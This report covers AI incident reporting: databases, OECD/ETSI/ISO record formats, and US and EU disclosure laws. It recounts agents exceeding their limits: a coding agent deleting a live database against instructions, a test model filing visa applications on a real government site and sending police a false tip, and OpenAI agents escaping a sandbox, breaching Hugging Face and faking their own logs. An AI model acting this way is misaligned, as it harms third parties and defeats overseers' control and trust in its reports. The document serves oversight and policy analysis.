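*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* proposes that analysts write a precise question before they count anything. Its SORT format has four parts: the subject at risk, the opportunity for harm, the risk event to count, and the timeframe. The worked example covers conversations in which US users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. For each calendar year, analysts would count the conversations in which the AI encouraged such thoughts or behaviour, or failed to discourage them.

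| What the researchers counted | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matching AIM entries | 8 | 77 |
| Harm count in AIM after removing duplicates and general stories | 1 | 4 |
| Matching AIID incidents | 2 | 12 |
| Harm count across those AIID incidents | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 |
| Estimated conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million |

News coverage explains much of the gap between 77 and 4. AIM groups articles over a four-day period, so coverage of a lawsuit filed months after a death can create another entry for the same case. The AIID's harm count rose sharply because two of the 2025 entries each covered many cases. One was based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thoughts, and the other on an assessment of harmful chatbot characters.

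The last row is a rough estimate that doesn't depend on press reports. It starts from OpenAI's figure that about 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers combined this with user numbers and OpenAI's own assessment of its models' answers, then assumed that other companies' chatbots were similar.

Total harm rose in every row, but the researchers estimated that the number of conversations in which users sought this kind of support grew from 4 million to 12 million. The share with a harmful or inadequate answer therefore fell from 60% to about a third. They call this pattern "mitigating", meaning that each use has become safer even though total harm may still be growing. Their model gave that label a probability of only 58.6% because the inputs are so uncertain.

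Press attention also affects which cases enter a database. Someone has to notice the harm, connect it to AI, record it and tell a journalist or another source that the database covers. This can happen within a day for a shocking chatbot answer in English, but a case about a credit-scoring model that penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English may never reach a database.

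Editors' interests also affect which incidents a database includes. At least 15 of the 148 incidents that the AIID added between May and July 2026 concern Kosovo. Atherton had noticed reports of manipulated election videos there and searched older local coverage for more. The search preserved cases that the international press had missed, but it doesn't show that Kosovo has an unusual number of AI incidents.

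### The Agent Incident Registry

General databases rarely record how an AI agent caused harm. *The Agent Incident Registry* (AIR), published in September 2026, requires fields for:

- the agent's role, which separates cases where it acted from those where it was the target or a person acted on its output;
- how much it did without human approval;
- what tools it could use;
- what set off the event;
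- whether a safeguard stopped it;
- a source and a quotation that support the record.

Curators mark a field as missing if the source doesn't supply the fact. They judge autonomy by what the agent did in the event, regardless of what its maker advertises. AIR also separates actual harm from a demonstration that harm is possible. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to make changes. AIR counts this deletion as actual harm. It classifies the Microsoft 365 Copilot flaw that received a CVE number as a demonstration, because nobody documented harm to a customer.

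The team searched 17 types of source, found 602 candidates and merged 115 duplicates, which left 487 records from 2022 to 2026.

| How the case became public | Records | With actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw disclosed to protect users | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Of the records, 38% involve actual harm, but this figure depends mostly on who publishes. If researchers and vendors had disclosed twice as many flaws, and harm had been just as rare among them, the figure would have been 27%, even though the agents were no safer. AIR's main analysis covers the 336 cases in which a generative AI agent acted, and 24% of these involved harm. Leaving out the ten websites that supplied the most records raises the share to 40%.

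The same problem affects a result about autonomy. In the main analysis, harm occurred in 8% of cases involving assistants and 54% of those involving fully autonomous agents. But 76 of the 83 assistant cases were disclosed flaws or research demonstrations, which rarely involve harm. In the full catalogue, after adjustment for how cases became public, the shares were 42% for assistants and 45% for fully autonomous agents.

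AIR's most useful result comes from a comparison with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 cases in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. AIR includes 92 failures that involved no attacker, such as an agent running a destructive command on its own, and InjecAgent has no cases like them. An agent could therefore get a perfect score on InjecAgent without being tested for the kind of failure that reportedly destroyed data on Replit.

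Some required fields are largely or entirely filled with unknowns. In 390 of the 487 cases, the sources don't show whether safeguards worked, and the level of access that the agent's tools had is unknown in all 487. A second person checked every record but could see the existing labels, so there is no independent measure of agreement. The researchers disclose that their employer sells security products for AI agents.

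### Rates of harm and repeated failures

None of these collections can show how often AI causes harm, because they don't record how much people use it. Self-driving vehicles are an exception, since US law requires certain crash reports and the industry publishes mileage. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* found that reported incidents rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but estimated mileage rose from 57 million to 187 million, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles. The 2025 mileage is an extrapolation, but without it the raw count would suggest that the vehicles were becoming more dangerous.

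Even the number of AI agent incidents is largely hidden. *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026) relays an Axios report of at least tens of thousands of incidents at OpenAI and other companies, most of which were not known to have caused real-world harm. AIR's records, like CVE totals, are no basis for ranking vendors.

Readers can spot repeated failures even in an incomplete list of incidents. Nine of the incidents in Atherton's list concern AI-generated errors in court documents, and the tools named include ChatGPT, Claude and Westlaw's CoCounsel. A law firm can learn from this that it will need to check citations whichever chatbot it uses. The list also includes reports of Waymo robotaxis entering light-rail tracks, a flooded road and closed motorway construction zones. Another robotaxi company could add all three situations to its tests without knowing how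 often they occur.

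## Draft standards for a common AI incident record

The people involved in an AI incident usually know more about it than the journalists public databases rely on. A standard form would let those people record what they know in fields that other organisations' software can read. The OECD published a list of 29 such fields in February 2025, and ETSI turned it into a technical specification in March 2026. Two international standards organisations, ISO and the IEC, are drafting their own standard, ISO/IEC 25870, from the same list.

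### From 88 criteria to 29

Perset and colleagues took 88 candidate fields from four sources: the OECD's framework for classifying AI systems, its news monitor (AIM), its portal for product recalls, and the AI Incident Database (AIID). The OECD kept the ten fields that appeared in at least three of the sources, including the country, the industry and the people affected. It then added 19 that appeared in fewer sources but that it considered essential, such as details of who is submitting the report.

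Only seven of the 29 fields are mandatory: the title, the description, how the AI system relates to the incident, who is reporting, supporting material, severity and type of harm. A report can therefore leave out the date, the country, the product and the company that made it.

The OECD framework makes only seven fields mandatory because the OECD wants anyone to be able to report an incident, and a patient harmed by a health app may not know whose model it uses. Organisations that adopt the framework can make more fields mandatory, but if each adds different ones, only the original seven will reliably appear in every report. Three of those (title, description and supporting material) are free text or attachments, which are hard to compare automatically.

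The 44 countries of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental initiative, approved the framework by consensus, according to *Common reporting framework for AI incidents*, the British standards body BSI's notice of the proposal to ISO. They aren't obliged to use it. Perset and colleagues only encourage national authorities to test it, and intend it to complement countries' existing reporting systems.

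### ETSI's directory

ETSI calls its format AI Common Incident Expression, or AICIE, and has published two parts. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 1* (2026) specifies a directory for finding incident records. A directory entry has five required fields: the version of the specification, the type of resource, its name, its address and a contact. Two optional fields cover access restrictions and any other information. The resource can be a repository of incident records, a technical specification, extra information such as a list of an AI system's components, or another directory.

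Since directories can list other directories, no central body has to run the system. A regulator's software could start with one directory, follow its links to others and find every repository they list. Any organisation can copy a directory to its own server, and a closed group can keep a private one. ETSI modelled the system on GCVE, the decentralised system for numbering software flaws.

ETSI copied GCVE's decentralisation but not its numbering. ETSI's directory points to whole repositories, not individual cases. Part 1 defines an identifier for each AI incident, but neither the directory entry nor the incident record has a field for it. If the health app's maker and the model's developer each filed a record of the warfarin case, software could find both records but would have no shared number to match them by. Either organisation could put a number under "additional information", but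 the other would have to know to look there.

### ETSI's incident record

ETSI's *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); AI Incident Reporting; Part 2* (2026) sets out the record. It has 30 fields, the OECD's 29 plus a version number, and eight of the 30 are required.

| Required field | What the reporter enters |
|---|---|
| Version | The version of the record format |
| Title | Free text |
| Description | Free text |
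| System relationship | Direct cause, contributing factor, human error, failure to act, overreliance and intentional misuse, omission of a legal obligation, or free text |
| Submitter | Name, affiliation, postal address, email and connection to the case |
| Supporting material | Preferably a link |
| Severity | Hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident, or free text |
| Harm type | Physical, psychological, environmental, reputational, economic/property, critical infrastructure, public interest, human or fundamental rights, or free text |

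The severity values follow the OECD's definitions, so they combine whether harm has happened with how bad it was or could be. Reporters may choose "one or more" of them, so a reporter who is unsure whether a case is a hazard or an incident can select both. Anyone counting the records then has to decide how to treat that case.

### The visa applications

In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had filed 20 visa applications on the US State Department's live website during internal tests. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model's task was to complete a practice version of a government form. When the practice page failed to load or the model closed it, the model went to the real site. It filed one application in May and 19 in August, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False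 Homicide Tip* (2026). All were incomplete, and the State Department confirmed that it had processed none of them and that its systems had not been compromised.

Suppose an engineer at the company and an official at the State Department each fill in ETSI's record. The two reporters and their entries are invented, and asterisks mark the required fields.

| Field | Engineer | Official |
|---|---|---|
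| Version* | 1.0.1 | 1.0.1 |
| Title* | Test agent submitted forms to live website | AI agent filed false visa applications |
| Description* | 20 incomplete applications, none processed | 20 incomplete applications, none processed |
| System relationship* | Human error | Direct cause |
| Submitter* | AI system developer or provider | Government or regulatory body |
| Supporting material* | Link to the company's report | Link to copies of the applications |
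| Severity* | Hazard | Incident |
| Harm type* | Public interest | Critical infrastructure |
| First known occurrence | May 2026 | May 2026 |
| Country | United States | United States |
| Product | Name of the model | Blank |
| Developer | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| Affected parties | Government | Government |
| Critical infrastructure affected | Blank | Government operations |
| Maximum autonomy | High | High |
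| Action taken | Prevention | Prevention |

Both reporters can defend their labels. The engineer chose "hazard" because no harm followed. The official could point out that ETSI lists government operations as critical infrastructure, and that disrupting critical infrastructure counts as harm. The specification doesn't define how much disruption is enough, so the official can argue that sorting out 20 false applications qualifies. "Serious incident" would be much harder to defend, because it requires a serious and irreversible disruption.

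US officials called the model's use of government systems "fraudulent", according to 中新经纬's *美国政府强制人工智能公司报告安全漏洞，AI曾虚报凶杀案线索，还提交签证申请* (2026), a Chinese report that relays Axios. Even if a court agreed, that alone wouldn't make the case an incident under ETSI's definition, which covers breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights. Laws against deceiving the government mostly have other purposes.

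The two reporters also disagree about the cause. The engineer blames the people who gave a test model access to the live internet, while the official blames the model, which submitted the forms. Both explanations are reasonable, and the format would let each reporter select both.

An outsider would struggle to fill in even the product's name. Izvestia Ukraine's headline, *Під час випробувань ШІ Claude Haiku самовільно подав 20 фейкових заявок* (2026), attributes the visa applications to Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. The article, which cites Bloomberg, also says Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a homicide, but EconoTimes reports that a different model sent it. Someone relying on the press might sensibly leave the product field blank, which the format allows.

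The number of incidents is also unclear. The 20 applications could be filed as one record, as two (one for May and one for August), or as 20. Political Wire's *AI Agents Tried to Fill Out Visa Forms* (2026) quotes a New York Times sentence that groups the applications with the police tip and attempts to get into other government websites. ETSI's definition of an incident includes a "series of events", so a company that wanted a low count could file everything as one incident.

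The record lacks separate fields for some of the most useful facts. It has a date for the first known occurrence but none for when the company discovered the problem or told anyone. Anthropic, for example, told US officials in early October, at least four months after the first application, but the record has no field for that date. Without these dates, readers can't tell how long a warning took or whether a company met a legal deadline that runs from the day it became aware of an incident.

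There is also no field for whether the system was in public use or under test. Cross reports that OpenAI disclosed similar cases in September, in which its agents interacted unexpectedly with several US government agencies' websites. An analyst looking for failures that began in a test environment would have to search the descriptions.

"Prevention" is also vague. Cross reports that Anthropic disabled live internet access for all agents during internal testing, whereas EconoTimes reports that Anthropic switched off some web functions and narrowed access. "Prevention" fits both accounts, though the first measure is much stricter.

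### Errors in ETSI's text

ETSI's severity list contains "incident" twice. The second is probably a copying mistake, because the OECD's list has "disaster" in that position and ETSI defines that term in Part 1. With the list as printed, someone reporting a disaster has to enter the word as free text or choose "serious incident".

ETSI's list of tasks that an AI system can perform also drops "content generation", which is in the OECD's version. That value is the best fit for the case that opens *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, the OECD's article promoting the framework, in which a woman lost 830,000 euros to fraudsters using fake videos and images of Brad Pitt.

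The definitions also make an incident's severity depend on where it happens. An ordinary incident includes a breach of any applicable law that protects fundamental rights. ETSI's definition of a serious incident, which borrows from the EU's AI Act, includes any infringement, however minor, of "Union law" protecting those rights. The same small breach of privacy could therefore count as serious in France but not in Brazil.

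The machine-readable version is in worse condition. ETSI prints a JSON Schema, a file that software uses to check whether a record has the required fields and permitted values. The annex that contains it is normative, which means that it forms part of the specification's requirements. But the schema isn't valid JSON, so software can't load it. JSON needs a comma between the items in a list, and the first list in the schema begins like this:

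```text
"direct cause"
"contributing factor",
```

A program reading the file would stop at the second line because of the missing comma. Other lists also lack commas, two values have no closing quotation mark, and five fields contain the expression `{true, false}`, which JSON doesn't allow. The schema for directory entries in Part 1 is missing a comma and a bracket.

Fixing the punctuation would expose a different set of problems, because the schema contradicts the written rules.

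| Written rule | Printed schema, once repaired |
|---|---|
| The reporter may choose several values | Accepts only one |
| The reporter may write in a value that isn't listed | Rejects anything not on the list |
| Capital letters don't matter | "Hazard" fails because the list has "hazard" |
| The submitter gives a name, address and email | Accepts only one of six labels, such as "AI system user" |
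| The format starts at version 1.0.0 | The format starts at version 1.0.1 |

A competent programmer could write a working schema in an afternoon, but programmers at two companies might repair the published one differently. If one company changes the second "incident" to "disaster" and the other deletes it, software at the company that deleted it will reject the other's disaster reports. ETSI treats the published PDF as the authoritative version, so neither repair would be official until ETSI issued a correction.

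These mistakes should be easy to correct while few organisations depend on the format. They suggest nobody loaded the printed schema into a program before publication, since any JSON parser would have reported an error.

### Near misses in the ISO draft

The OECD presented its framework to the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI in spring 2025 and asked for an international standard. The reasoning, according to BSI's notice, was that regulators were starting to require incident reports, and without a standard each country might design its own form.

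*Role of ISO/IEC 25870*, by the project's editor, Michael Garris, describes the May 2026 draft as having 36 data elements in five categories: administrative information, the incident, the AI system, analysis of the incident, and other matters. The incident category, which covers the harm, is the largest. The drafters had compared the OECD's list with CVE, MITRE's ATLAS, reporting systems for medical devices and consumer products, the EU's AI Act, and California's law on frontier AI.

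One of the draft's guiding principles is to stay compatible with the OECD's framework, but it defines an incident more broadly. Garris quotes the definition as an event associated with an AI system "that results or can result in harm", with a note that this includes near misses. The OECD and ETSI call an event an incident only if harm has happened.

Suppose a company records 100 events in a year, of which ten injured someone and 90 were near misses. Under ETSI's definitions it had ten incidents and 90 hazards, while under the ISO draft it had 100 incidents. A newspaper comparing the company with a competitor that had the same record but used the other definition could easily conclude that one was ten times as dangerous as the other.

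| | OECD framework | ETSI specification | ISO/IEC draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | February 2025 | March 2026 | Due October 2027 |
| Number of fields | 29 | 30 | 36 in May 2026 |
| A patient bleeds after a chatbot's bad advice | Incident | Incident | Incident |
| A pharmacist stops the patient in time | Hazard | Hazard | Incident |
| An engineer finds the fault before anyone uses the chatbot | Hazard | Hazard | Possibly neither |

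The last row shows why the sum of ETSI's hazards and incidents might not match ISO's total. Under the OECD's definition, which ETSI adopted, a fault can be a hazard before it has affected anyone. The ISO definition requires an event, and it's debatable whether finding a fault counts as one.

Software could still translate between the two if ISO keeps the OECD's severity values. A report of an ISO "incident" could then have the severity "hazard", and an analyst could separate out the near misses. But the total alone would not show the distinction.

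Under the ISO definition, the engineer and the official in the visa case might agree that it was an incident, but they could still disagree about whether 20 incomplete applications were ever capable of causing harm.

BSI's notice gives an earlier scope limited to incidents "that have occurred", though it says these need not have caused harm. *Data elements for reporting AI system incidents*, the project's entry at the Serbian standards body ISS, still used that wording in June 2026. The newer draft is clearer, because a near miss is an event that has occurred even if it caused no harm.

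The draft doesn't cover who must report an incident, when, or to whom. Two countries could adopt the standard and still collect very different cases. One might require reports of near misses and the other only reports of deaths, so their totals would not be comparable even though their records had the same fields.

Publication is some way off. ISO's *Data elements for reporting AI system incidents* listed the project in June 2026 at stage 20.00, meaning that a working group has prepared a draft. The next stage is a committee draft, but the project was not among those ISO registered in July (ISO, 2026). The committee draft is followed by a draft international standard, which needs approval from at least 75% of the national bodies that vote, and then by a final draft. Garris gives the target date as 19 October 2027.

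### Logs, attacks and causes

Academic proposals specify details that the OECD's list mostly leaves to free text. *Standardised Schema and Taxonomy for AI Incident Databases in Critical Digital Infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) proposes fields for an incident's causes as well as its severity and harms. The OECD's list covers causes mainly with checkboxes, such as whether the training data or the interaction of several AI systems played a part. These help analysts find similar cases, but engineers trying to prevent a repeat need to know what went wrong with the data.

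*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends giving investigators the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. In the visa case, the logs should show whether the practice page failed to load or the model closed it. The documentation could show what instructions the model had, and the tool information could show whether the testers meant to give it access to the live web. These facts would help settle whether "human error" or "direct cause" was the better label.

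ETSI's record can include a link to such evidence but doesn't require one. A public form may be the wrong place for logs, because they can contain private data or details that would help others repeat the failure. Ezell and colleagues separate what belongs in a report from what companies should keep and give to investigators on request. A short common record could work well with that arrangement if it had a stable identifier for investigators to cite.

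Reports of attacks on AI systems need other details, such as the attacker's method and the weakness they used. Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024) argue in *Position: A taxonomy for reporting and describing AI security incidents* that such attacks should have their own reporting scheme, with machine-readable records that link to existing databases. ETSI found while preparing its specification that people working on AI safety and AI security need different information, and it has announced a third part for security incidents.

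Researchers have also built ontologies, which define concepts and the relationships between them. Golpayegani, Pandit and Lewis (2022) based AIRO, an ontology of AI risks, on the proposed EU AI Act and ISO's risk management standards. It links the source of a risk to its consequences and their effects on people, and it can help determine whether a system is "high-risk" under the Act. They tested it on cases from the AIAAIC database.

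Such links would be useful when an incident has two causes and two types of harm. Software can't tell from an ETSI record which cause led to which harm, whereas an ontology can connect them. But someone has to establish and enter each connection. Public sources already leave many of the Agent Incident Registry's fields unknown, so a more detailed format would probably leave many more blanks unless companies filled it in themselves.

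### Adoption so far

There is little public evidence that anyone files reports in these formats. The example directory in ETSI's Part 1 lists only the specification's two parts and a repository whose address is marked "TBD". The OECD planned to use the 29 criteria both for reports the public submits through its news monitor, AIM, and for labeling news stories. That would test the framework in practice, especially if two people independently reported the same event.

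CVE spread because customers wanted to combine the output of several security tools. No comparable group of customers is asking AI companies for incident records in one format, so the demand will probably have to come from regulators. After the visa episode, Cross reports, a White House task force told AI companies to immediately disclose unauthorised behaviour by agents and called this "not optional". A company reporting to several governments would benefit from one form that they all accepted. If each government designs its own form first, the ISO standard will be an additional form that has to be mapped to the others.

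Waiting for the standard also has a drawback, because incidents recorded in the meantime may lack fields it requires. But there is still time to add an identifier and a date of discovery to the draft, and neither would break compatibility with the OECD's list.

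## The Hugging Face breach of 2026 under different reporting rules

A standard incident form has no effect unless someone is required to fill it in. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the site where developers share AI models. California and the EU already had laws on reporting AI incidents, and New York had passed one. Both companies have published dated accounts of what they did, which make it possible to work out what each law would have added.

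### Who told whom

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), a blog post of 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent had gained access to some internal data sets and credentials. The company had informed law enforcement but did not yet know who was responsible or which model the agent used. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the agent had used its models.

| Date in 2026 | Who told whom | Form |
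|---|---|---|
| 6 July | OpenAI told a software supplier about a flaw that its agents had used in an earlier episode | Private report |
| By 16 July | Hugging Face told law enforcement about the intrusion | Report |
| 16 July | Hugging Face told the public | Blog post |
| 17 July | OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data | Customer enquiry |
| 20 July | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible | Direct contact |
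| 21 July | OpenAI told the public | Blog post |
| Late July | Both companies published more detail | A 23-page report from Hugging Face and a seven-point update from OpenAI |
| 5 August | OpenAI staff briefed security researchers | Conference talk |
| Late August | Two outside research groups published their findings | Report |
| No date given | OpenAI told law enforcement and EU authorities | Notifications |

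Most of the dates come from OpenAI's later technical report. Fortune (2026) describes the late July publications. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports a spokesperson's statement that OpenAI had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities.

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer, unaware that its own agents were the intruder. Three days later, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face again. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had come across the name of an OpenAI server. By comparing these details, the companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same incident.

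Counting from 20 July, OpenAI took only a day to tell the public, but there had been earlier signs. In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents getting internet access they weren't allowed. A monitoring tool raised an alert about the agents on 27 June, and the staff on call advised that the test could continue. After a second alert, on 5 July, OpenAI took a compromised service offline, and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July. The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

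### What each law required

The table leaves out the general laws on data breaches and cyberattacks, which may have applied to Hugging Face as the victim.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU, general-purpose models | EU, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A "critical safety incident", in most cases one with death, injury or catastrophic harm | Close to California's | A serious incident involving a model with systemic risk | A serious incident involving a high-risk system |
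| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for widespread infringements or disrupted critical infrastructure |
| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities | The national market surveillance authority |
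| Required content | Date, short description, why the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use | Similar to California's | Dates, harm, chain of events, model, causes and response | Set out in the Commission's draft template |
| Publication | Exempt from public-records requests; yearly anonymised summary | Yearly report by the office | None required | None required |
| Position in July 2026 | In force, but officials said the breach fell below the threshold | Not yet in force | In force; OpenAI notified the authorities | Did not apply |

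**California.** Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told a state hearing on 10 August that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident, and the breach did not cause the harm that three of them require. Two require death or bodily injury, and the third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

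The fourth kind, a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, doesn't require an injury but excludes tests designed to bring out that behaviour. KQED reads the law as excluding OpenAI's evaluation, but that evaluation was designed to measure hacking ability, and the outside researchers found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. An official could therefore have argued for a report, but would still have had to show that catastrophic risk had materially increased. The law doesn't specify how large an increase is enough.

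Amendments to SB 53 raised the reporting threshold by limiting some categories to incidents that actually result in harm, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. The Office of Emergency Services defends the narrower law, telling Mission Local that it "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

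A second reporting channel in SB 53 might have picked up the problem. According to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*, large developers must send the office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. These summaries cover general risks, so a developer could describe weak test environments without mentioning a particular break-in. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* supports a limited law but raises the concern that the summaries could become a formality, because companies must file them even when nothing has changed.

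New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its 72-hour reporting deadline is much shorter than California's, but the final version follows California's definition of a reportable incident so closely that the breach would probably have fallen below its threshold too. The version the legislature first passed, in June 2025, would have been easier to apply to OpenAI's agents because it also covered a model that acted without a user's request, if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

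Both state laws put the duty to report on the developers of the largest models. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) responds to New York's rules by calling for independent incident reporting as well. It cites a June 2026 demonstration by University of Toronto researchers that freely available models could power a worm that adapts as it spreads between devices. If someone released such a worm, the model's developer might never learn of it, and the person who released it would be unlikely to report it.

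**The EU's rules for general-purpose models.** Article 55 of the AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets reporting deadlines in days, while the Act itself does not. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Each period starts when the developer learns that its model was involved. Based on OpenAI's dates, the five-day limit would have expired on 25 July.

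OpenAI notified EU authorities, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI. It is less clear that OpenAI was required to do so. Küsters notes in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the EU AI Act exempts testing before a model reaches the market. The model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. But GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does not describe as a pre-release model, also took part, so the exemption may not cover the whole event.

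The Commission has had a form for these reports since 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. Filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains.

Outsiders can't easily check whether companies report on time. In the spring of 2026, OpenAI agents took over a disused German wiki and exchanged messages on it. The public learned of this only when Reuters reported it in September. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* quotes a European Commission spokesperson who confirmed that OpenAI had filed a report but would not say when. Unless the date is published, nobody outside the Commission and OpenAI can tell whether OpenAI filed it without undue delay.

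**Article 73** covers only high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices, and an agent taking a hacking test isn't one. A system's intended use determines whether it is high-risk, so the article wouldn't have applied even if the same agents had shut down a power station. The code of practice would have given OpenAI two days to report such a shutdown.

Article 73 has little to apply to until the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems take effect. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act in force since 27 July 2026, postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

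When it does apply, companies will have another form to fill in. The European Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 (2025) excludes general-purpose models, so two articles of the same law have separate templates. The Commission does want to align its monitoring with the OECD's framework. According to Mondaq, banks already report serious computer failures on standard templates under another EU law. They will have to report an AI incident under the AI Act as well only if it affects fundamental rights, for example through discriminatory lending.

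None of these deadlines would have made the news public sooner, because OpenAI published one day after it linked its agents to the breach. The delay came earlier, between the first alert on 27 June and the discovery on 20 July. To shorten that period, a law would have to cover tests that go wrong before anyone outside the company is hurt.

### The US federal response

When the breach happened, the federal government was still in the early stages of planning for AI incidents. That May, two federal officials gave a presentation subtitled "Sketching the Problem Space" (Raunak and Cihon, *AI Incident Management*, 2026). In September, Axios reported that the White House's new framework for advanced AI had no process for companies to report publicly on real-world incidents caused by unreleased models (*Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, 2026).

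The government acted in October, after Anthropic disclosed its test model's visa applications. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) reports that this case prompted the first "action" by the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. The task force demanded that developers disclose incidents immediately and act quickly to remedy any harm. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes the task force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

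A requirement to report "immediately" leaves open when the reporting period starts, even though it sounds stricter than a 72-hour limit. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) gives the dates for another of Anthropic's cases, in which a model sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about a homicide. The model sent the tip in July, Anthropic noticed in late September, and the police heard in early October. They complained of a delay of about two months. If the reporting period starts when a company notices the incident, Anthropic may have been only days late, or not late at all.

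Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* that the task force adopted its charter at a meeting in mid-October. At the same meeting, it put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for companies to report breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials.

The next day NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), a set of ten voluntary practices for companies that train or test advanced agents. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. The definition covers training and evaluation, and an incident counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. A "near-miss" is an event that carried a foreseeable or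 imminent risk of becoming a control incident but didn't become one.

The Hugging Face breach clearly fits these definitions, because OpenAI told its agents to hack within a test and they attacked another company. The agents' activity that triggered the 27 June alert may also fit, as a control incident or a near miss. If so, OpenAI would have had something to report at least two weeks before the break-in.

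If an agent obeys an attacker's hidden instructions, the agencies treat its actions as instructed and do not class the result as a control incident. They also distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source of the problem, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a computer system or information is the target. In July, OpenAI had a control incident and Hugging Face had a cybersecurity incident. A database that counted both companies' reports would count the breach twice unless someone linked the reports.

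Three of the ten practices concern reporting: companies should coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. The agencies also ask companies to set up a channel for reports from outsiders. Such a channel would not have helped Hugging Face at first, because it didn't know whose model had attacked it.

Companies are supposed to define their own incident criteria and severity scores. The agencies list common scores as future work, so two companies can follow the same practice and rank the same event differently.

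Severity scores would also help governments decide when to alert one another. California's officials may share a report with the federal government and other state agencies, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), but that list doesn't include foreign governments. The affected wiki was German, and developers around the world use Hugging Face. A rule such as "warn other countries about every critical incident" would work only if the countries graded incidents in roughly the same way.

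### Short deadlines and broad triggers

Companies have long objected to rules that make them report quickly and often. Their main experience with such rules comes from a 2022 US law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours. When CISA proposed detailed rules in 2024, industry groups complained that the rules covered too many organisations and minor events, and would make security staff write reports when they should be containing an attack. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that four years after Congress passed the law, "reportable incident" still had no settled definition. It expects the term "critical safety incident" to cause similar trouble in AI.

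The breach gives some support to the objection to short deadlines. OpenAI's first statement, on 21 July, described an attack on Hugging Face. A week later the company added that its agents had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services. A report filed within 72 hours would have left those services out.

A regulator can deal with this by accepting an incomplete first report. Under the EU's code of practice, a company should send updates at least every four weeks while an incident is unresolved and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. On the first day, the company then needs to know little more than that something has happened and that its model was involved.

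The objection that broad triggers would produce too many reports is harder to answer. OpenAI searched millions of records of its models' training and test runs for similar behaviour. If a law required a report every time an agent tried to get around a restriction, officials could receive more than they could read, and a serious one might look like the rest. After the 27 June alert, OpenAI's own staff linked the activity to the test and let it continue, and an official with a one-page summary might well have done the same.

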